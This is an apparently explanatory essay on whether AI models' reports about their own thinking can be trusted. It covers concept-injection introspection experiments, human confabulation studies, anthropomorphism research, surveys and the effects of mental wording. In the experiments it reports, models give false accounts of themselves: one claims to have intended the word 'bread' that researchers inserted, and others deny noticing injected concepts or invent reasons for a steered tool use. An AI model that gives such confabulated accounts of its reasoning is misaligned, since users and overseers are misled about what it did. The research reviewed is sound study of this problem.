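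To succeed, the model had to say that it detected an injected concept before naming it, and then name it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so a correct report was probably at least about seven times as likely after an injection as without one (0.20/0.03).

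A "no" was much weaker evidence, because an injected concept could affect the model's words while the model denied noticing it. When Lindsey injected "ocean" in one trial, the model wrote that it didn't detect an injected thought and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

To check whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey asked unrelated questions that the model normally answered "no". The injections did not make it say yes more often. The explanation of the set-up did matter. When he left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

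The training that follows learning to predict text also made a large difference. Models without it often claimed to detect a thought when there was none, and none of them gave correct reports more often than false alarms would explain. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also raised many false alarms. How readily a model reports an internal state therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it to answer.

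Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the claim "I considered both options", because it asked a model about its intentions. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. So its answer depended on its earlier internal states as well as the text. The experiment also shows that such reports can be wrong, since the model claimed to have intended a word that Lindsey had chosen.

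### Noticing that something is unusual

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large models with public weights, using 821 concepts, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The table shows the highest rate at any layer, counting only coherent responses.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
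| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the concept, we would expect wrong guesses to be related to it, as "ship" is to "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They think the correct answers occur because the injection itself makes a model more likely to mention the injected concept.

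Lederman and Mahowald's control questions weaken the result further. At one of the best layers, with the injection on, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands and 16.3% of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it said yes as often about injections into another model as about injections into itself. At the best layers, it still said yes more often to the original question than to any control question, so they think some real detection remains.

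They also found that a model can answer "no" even when its middle layers carry a signal of the injection. In trials where the models denied an injection, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in those layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and then fell in the late layers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) likewise looked for weak signals in the output scores of a smaller Qwen model. It injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so any later sign of detection had to come from what the network had stored about that turn.

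In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether even the detection is introspection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same cases. So they added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four models with public weights often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Such a report may show that a model detected something unusual, but it doesn't establish that someone changed its activations.

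Singh and colleagues add that perfect detection would not be enough, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, without representing anything about the system's own states. They want evidence of a separate process that represents those states. Lindsey's fourth condition is much the same, and he accepts that he has not directly shown that it is met. A report that fails this demanding standard can still be useful, just as a driver can rely on a fuel gauge that has no representation of itself.

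Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study of conflicts much like the one in the laboratory's report. In that study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models evidence that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as a statement that the capital of France is Rome. They measured which of the two answers was stronger in the activations and sorted the cases into three groups. The models could often predict the group, which looked like introspection about competing beliefs.

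But a linear probe did at least as well when given only the network's initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". On one measure, Gemma 3-27B predicted the right group 48% of the time and the probe 57%. The probe had no information about the conflict inside the model, so the model could have made its predictions without that information too.

The same problem affects the user's question about nine and twelve. Both figures are in the report, so a model could reread them, infer that a careful reader would have considered both, and say that it did. Its answer might be true, but anyone who had read the same conversation could have given it.

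### People's reports about themselves

Psychologists have found that people often do the same. In their 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by talking about the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the pair's position, and when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices largely using common ideas about what influences people, which is why outside observers often give the same explanations.

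In experiments on choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the rejected photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The model that explained why it had meant to write "bread" made a similar mistake, as did the models that invented reasons for using a tool after researchers had steered them towards it.

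Lederman and Mahowald see a closer parallel in how the mistakes arise. On their reading of Nisbett and Wilson, people can detect that something unusual has happened in their thinking, then make up an account of what it was. Qwen's "apple" would be such an account.

The people in these studies were thinking, although their reports were wrong. The shoppers compared the stockings and chose, and were mistaken only about what had influenced them. Considering something doesn't require reporting it accurately afterwards, or reporting it at all, so a model's false account of how it reached an answer doesn't show that it considered nothing.

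However, the comparison gives no positive reason to think that models consider anything. These experiments weaken shoppers' explanations as evidence that they think, but we have plenty of other evidence that they do. For a model, the other evidence has to come from experiments on its activations and from changing the reasons it is given.

Such experiments could also directly test the sentence "I considered both options". Researchers would need runs with identical text but different internal states, so that the model couldn't get the answer by rereading. They might suppress the activations that represent twelve as a possible figure, keep only the runs where the model still wrote the same reply, and then stop the intervention and ask whether it had considered both. If the model answered yes as often as it did without the intervention, the user would have no reason to rely on its answer.

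## Why people attribute thought to chatbots and how wording matters

If the model's own account of its thinking is weak evidence, the user may rely on her impression instead. When she reads "These two statements conflict. Which is right?", it seems obvious to her that the model considered the contradiction. Psychologists studied impressions like this long before chatbots existed.

### How little it takes

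In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved about. Viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and later research on why people see machines as human-like. Even simple patterns of motion can make a shape seem alive or seem to have a goal.

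Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, argues that people have this tendency because mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is much less harmful than missing a real one. Suppose missing a predator is 1,000 times as harmful as running away. Running is then the better choice whenever the probability of a predator is above 1 in 1,000, so someone who runs exactly when she should may be running from nothing almost every time. Nobody has measured these harms for our ancestors, but the argument shows how a tendency that is usually wrong could still have been useful.

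The mental qualities people attribute to a machine also depend on their own beliefs. Spatola and colleagues showed people examples of humans interacting with robots. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs (for example, that objects or places have a spirit) attributed more thought to the robots but not more emotion. Among Western participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs attributed more emotion but not more thought.

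Chatbots also use language, which until recently only people could use well. Freire and colleagues coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They reserve it for cases where the text is not enough evidence for the capacity someone attributes to the chatbot. Calling an attribution linguistic pareidolia therefore can't show that it is wrong, because one must first show that the evidence is insufficient.

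The best-known case is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Users credited it with understanding, which its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, called "powerful delusional thinking" (Peters, 2026, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*). Researchers now call it the ELIZA effect when people attribute more understanding, empathy or intelligence to a program than its workings justify.

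Cappelen and Dever argue that language models differ from ELIZA because the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a model. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might just strengthen the ELIZA effect. Cappelen and Dever are right that a few keyword rules could not keep up such a conversation, so the explanation of how ELIZA works doesn't apply to language models. The correct explanation could still be one on which the model understands nothing.

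We know that ELIZA's users were wrong because anyone can read its rules and see how little they do. Psychology explains why the users made this mistake, but it doesn't establish that it was one. If the shapes in Heider and Simmel's film had marked the positions of three children in a playground, seen from above, viewers would have seen the same pursuit and been right.

So we can't tell whether the model considered the contradiction from how readily people say it did. Freire and colleagues likewise accept that some psychological attributions to AI systems are correct, and they want separate evidence for each capacity. They doubt most such attributions to current models, partly because the models learn from text rather than by acting in the world.

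### What people tell surveys

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports the newest survey, conducted in 2025. It asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI whether AI is capable of "thinking and being conscious". About half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 1.44 for the public and 2.22 for the practitioners. The practitioners' higher average is some evidence against the view that people attribute minds to AI only because they don't know how it works, although the practitioners were also more positive about AI in general.

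The sample doesn't represent any population. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most were European. The question also combines thinking with consciousness, so someone who believes that AI can think but isn't conscious has no good way to answer it.

In other surveys, people were far more willing to attribute minds to AI. Two-thirds of people in a 2024 study thought that tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a survey by Anthis and colleagues in which about 20% of a representative sample of US adults thought that sentient AI already existed. The Collective Intelligence Project, which polls people in more than 70 countries, found that 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or had had a similar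 experience. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious.

These figures measure different things. Someone can feel for a moment that a chatbot understands her and not believe it an hour later. She can also think that it might be conscious but probably isn't. None of the figures measures how many people think a chatbot considered something before giving a particular reply.

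People who give the same answer can have different attitudes. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" might have, from pretence to delusion. The company that makes Replika, a companion chatbot, advertises it as a friend that "cares" but states on another page that it is not sentient. A survey respondent might give the answer she thinks the researchers expect. A user might treat a chatbot's feelings as real only while chatting, much as people do with a cartoon character's.

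Another possibility is what the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called acceptance, using a claim as a premise without judging it true. Scientists do this when they calculate with Newton's mechanics, knowing that a better theory has replaced it. A programmer who says "the model thinks the file exists" may be doing the same. Her sentence is then an as-if attribution, even though she relies on it all day. Conversely, a user might sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious and still feel guilty after insulting it. A survey of who believes such sentences would have to check whether people also use them in their reasoning and decisions.

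### Risks

Freire and colleagues list 21 risks of treating AI systems as human-like without good evidence. They sort the risks into five groups, which concern what people believe, their emotional attachments, their control over their own decisions, moral responsibility, and effects on institutions and society.

Over-reliance is among the better-studied risks. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an AI system. Accurate advice improved their answers, but faulty advice made them do worse than people without AI. Consulting the system also made people more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers. But Shaw and Nave didn't vary how human the system seemed, so anthropomorphism may not have contributed to these effects.

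The evidence on attachment has a different weakness. Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts from a forum for Replika users and found that some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's emotional needs, occasionally ahead of their own. We can't estimate how common this is from people who post about their mental health on such a forum.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more emotions and feelings were slightly less likely to, and attributing consciousness to it wasn't associated with taking more advice. If these links are causal, which the study doesn't establish, saying "the model considered the contradiction" matters more for trust than saying "the model was puzzled by it".

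People can trust a model too much even when they are right to attribute thought to it. A model might notice that two figures conflict, weigh them and still settle on the wrong one, as a careful chemist sometimes does.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

Many critics of mental vocabulary assume that it changes how readers see AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 people in the United States. Participants answered questions about AI, read several pages about language models or recommendation systems, and answered again. Half of these texts used mental or agentive wording, such as that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half had the same content in plainer words, so that this phrase became "the mechanisms behind them". The effect of the wording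 is

(after − before, with mental wording) − (after − before, with plain wording).

If agreement with a statement rose by 0.3 points among readers of the mental wording and by 0.2 points among other readers, the effect of the mental wording would be 0.1 points.

The data favoured no difference between the wordings for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including blame for harm, loss of control and AI's effect on society, and were inconclusive for the other. The method could detect changes of opinion, because another group viewed AI's effect on society clearly more negatively after reading articles warning of catastrophe.

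The results were less clear for the texts about language models alone. Seven outcomes favoured no difference, and the result for blaming the AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also didn't ask directly whether AI systems think or understand. Their closest measure was a task in which participants described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. After the texts about language models, participants who had read the mental wording used no more mental language than the others did. The data were about 18 times more probable if the wording made no difference than if it did. But one reading session can't show the effect of years of headlines, and most participants had probably seen many already.

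Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pairs of invented products, one described in human-like terms and the other not, and asked which they would trust more. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. In the first of the two studies, they did slightly prefer products described with words for thinking, such as "know" or "decide", choosing them in 363 of 642 answers about personal trust (57%). But these products were all recommendation systems or personal assistants, so the preference might not extend to other kinds.

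*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested whether wording changes how much people blame an AI. In the study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put people in hospital. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error" and used what it "knew" about patients, while in the other it "generated" a recommendation from the company's data. On a scale from 1 to 100, average blame for the AI was 50 with the first wording and 49 with the second. Only students with little experience of AI blamed it more when the story described it as an agent.

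Petersen and Almor also conclude that this wording reduced blame on the company. But the company's average blame was slightly higher with this wording (72 against 69), so their conclusion depends on how their statistical model adjusts for experience. Larger studies would need to confirm both effects before anyone based a policy on them.

How an interface presents a model may matter more than a few words in an article. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people used chatbots that displayed their "thinking" before they replied, and many took the delay as a sign of effort. Users of a chatbot designed for emotional support felt that it was pausing to think about them. The display led users of a chatbot designed to give expert advice to describe more trust. Users were reacting to the delay and the displayed text as well as the word "thinking".

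### Naming what a model does

Researchers can also mislead themselves. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised what he called wishful mnemonics, such as the name UNDERSTAND for part of a program. The name may convince the programmer that the program understands, but the program would run the same way if she gave that part any other name.

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection to calling the text that a model writes before its answer "thoughts" or a "reasoning trace". Freire and colleagues report that Kambhampati's group prefers "intermediate computations". The group argues that the usual words create false confidence in models and have led even experts towards questionable research. The small maze networks support part of this argument. They benefited from training on searches of other mazes, so the text before an answer need not be reasoning about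 the question.

Calling the text "intermediate computations" also involves an assumption, if the phrase implies that the text is a step towards the answer. On easy questions, a model may keep writing after its answer has stopped changing. Describing that extra text as a step in computing the answer is no more accurate than describing it as a thought about the answer.

Defenders of mental terms argue that the terms help people predict what a model will do. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) points out that a complete theory of a network would be a list of billions of facts, such as the weight of a certain connection being 0.95423, and that the only way to predict the network's behaviour from this list is to run the network. Worden uses this to argue that neural networks are unsafe without outside controls, not to defend mental terms. But it also supports that defence, because a user who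 can't do anything with the weights can still predict a good deal by taking the intentional stance, which means treating the model as if it had beliefs and goals.

A language model can be described at levels between its weights and its supposed thoughts, and some of these descriptions predict its behaviour better than mental terms do. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised conflicting passages, "it relies too heavily on whichever passage comes first" probably predicted the summary better than "it weighed the evidence". Calling a model's written reasoning "thought" also leads people to expect that changing the text will change the answer, but on easy questions it often doesn't. A mental term is worth keeping where it leads people to correct predictions.

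### Denying too much

Freire and colleagues repeat AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's advice to write that an AI system's output contains the answer, instead of "the AI system knows the answer." This wording avoids attributing knowledge to the system, but it is equally true of a printed encyclopedia. Suppose researchers found an internal state that represented a conflict between two statements, and the model's objection disappeared when they removed that state. Writing only that the model's output contained an objection would omit the most important finding, that the objection depended on the model representing the conflict.

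The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of anthropocentric bias, which includes denying that a model has a capacity because it exercises that capacity differently from humans. De Waal called a similar bias about animals anthropodenial. For example, a Claude model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the final digits. It was still adding, even though schools don't teach that method.

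Failures can mislead people in the same way, as an example from Keller and Eisenmann shows. In a standard test of whether someone can track other people's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so the right answer is that she believes it contains chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. He concluded that such models probably can't represent what others believe.

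Pi and colleagues then examined the mistakes and found that many occurred because the model had not worked out that people can see what is in a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, many of the mistakes disappeared. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the lesson applies to newer ones. A model that misses the contradiction in the laboratory's report might be able to detect contradictions but not know that a sealed sample can't have been tested.

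A model's success on a test made for humans should be treated with the same care. Early models did very well on published tests of this kind, which were probably in their training text, but GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on a newly written set.

The charge of bias has limits. If producing the right words were enough for intelligence, Block's lookup machine would be intelligent. We have to say what a capacity requires without simply describing how people do it. The functional definition of considering does this, since it doesn't mention neurons or an inner voice. The charge also doesn't refute Searle, who objects to crediting any program with understanding, whether or not its steps resemble human ones.

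### Three ways to write the sentence

The user, telling a colleague what happened with the report on the twelve samples, could replace "The model considered the contradiction" with any of three more exact sentences.

"The model wrote that the two statements conflict" commits her only to what is in the reply, which her colleague can check by reading it. The sentence would be true even if the model had only produced a stock phrase.

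If she writes "The model registered that the two statements conflict, and this affected its reply," she is claiming that a state inside the model represented the conflict and helped produce the reply. To support this, she would need results from probes and steering, or at least evidence that the objection disappears when someone edits the report so that the statements agree. She has not claimed that the model is conscious or that it understands anything in Searle's sense.

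*"The model understood that the two statements conflict and thought about which was right before it asked"* commits her to a theory of meaning on which the model can understand the report, and to the claim that it weighed nine against twelve in some way. Searle would reject the theory whatever the experiments found. Experiments could count against the second claim even if everyone agreed about understanding, for example if reasons for preferring one figure never made any difference to what the model did.

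Readers may take "considered" in either of the last two ways. Freire and colleagues accept mental terms as shorthand when the writer makes their scope clear, so she could keep the word and add that she means only that the conflict registered and affected the reply. Writing that the model replied "as if it had considered" the contradiction is not necessarily safer, because many readers will take that to mean that it hadn't, and she would need evidence for that too.
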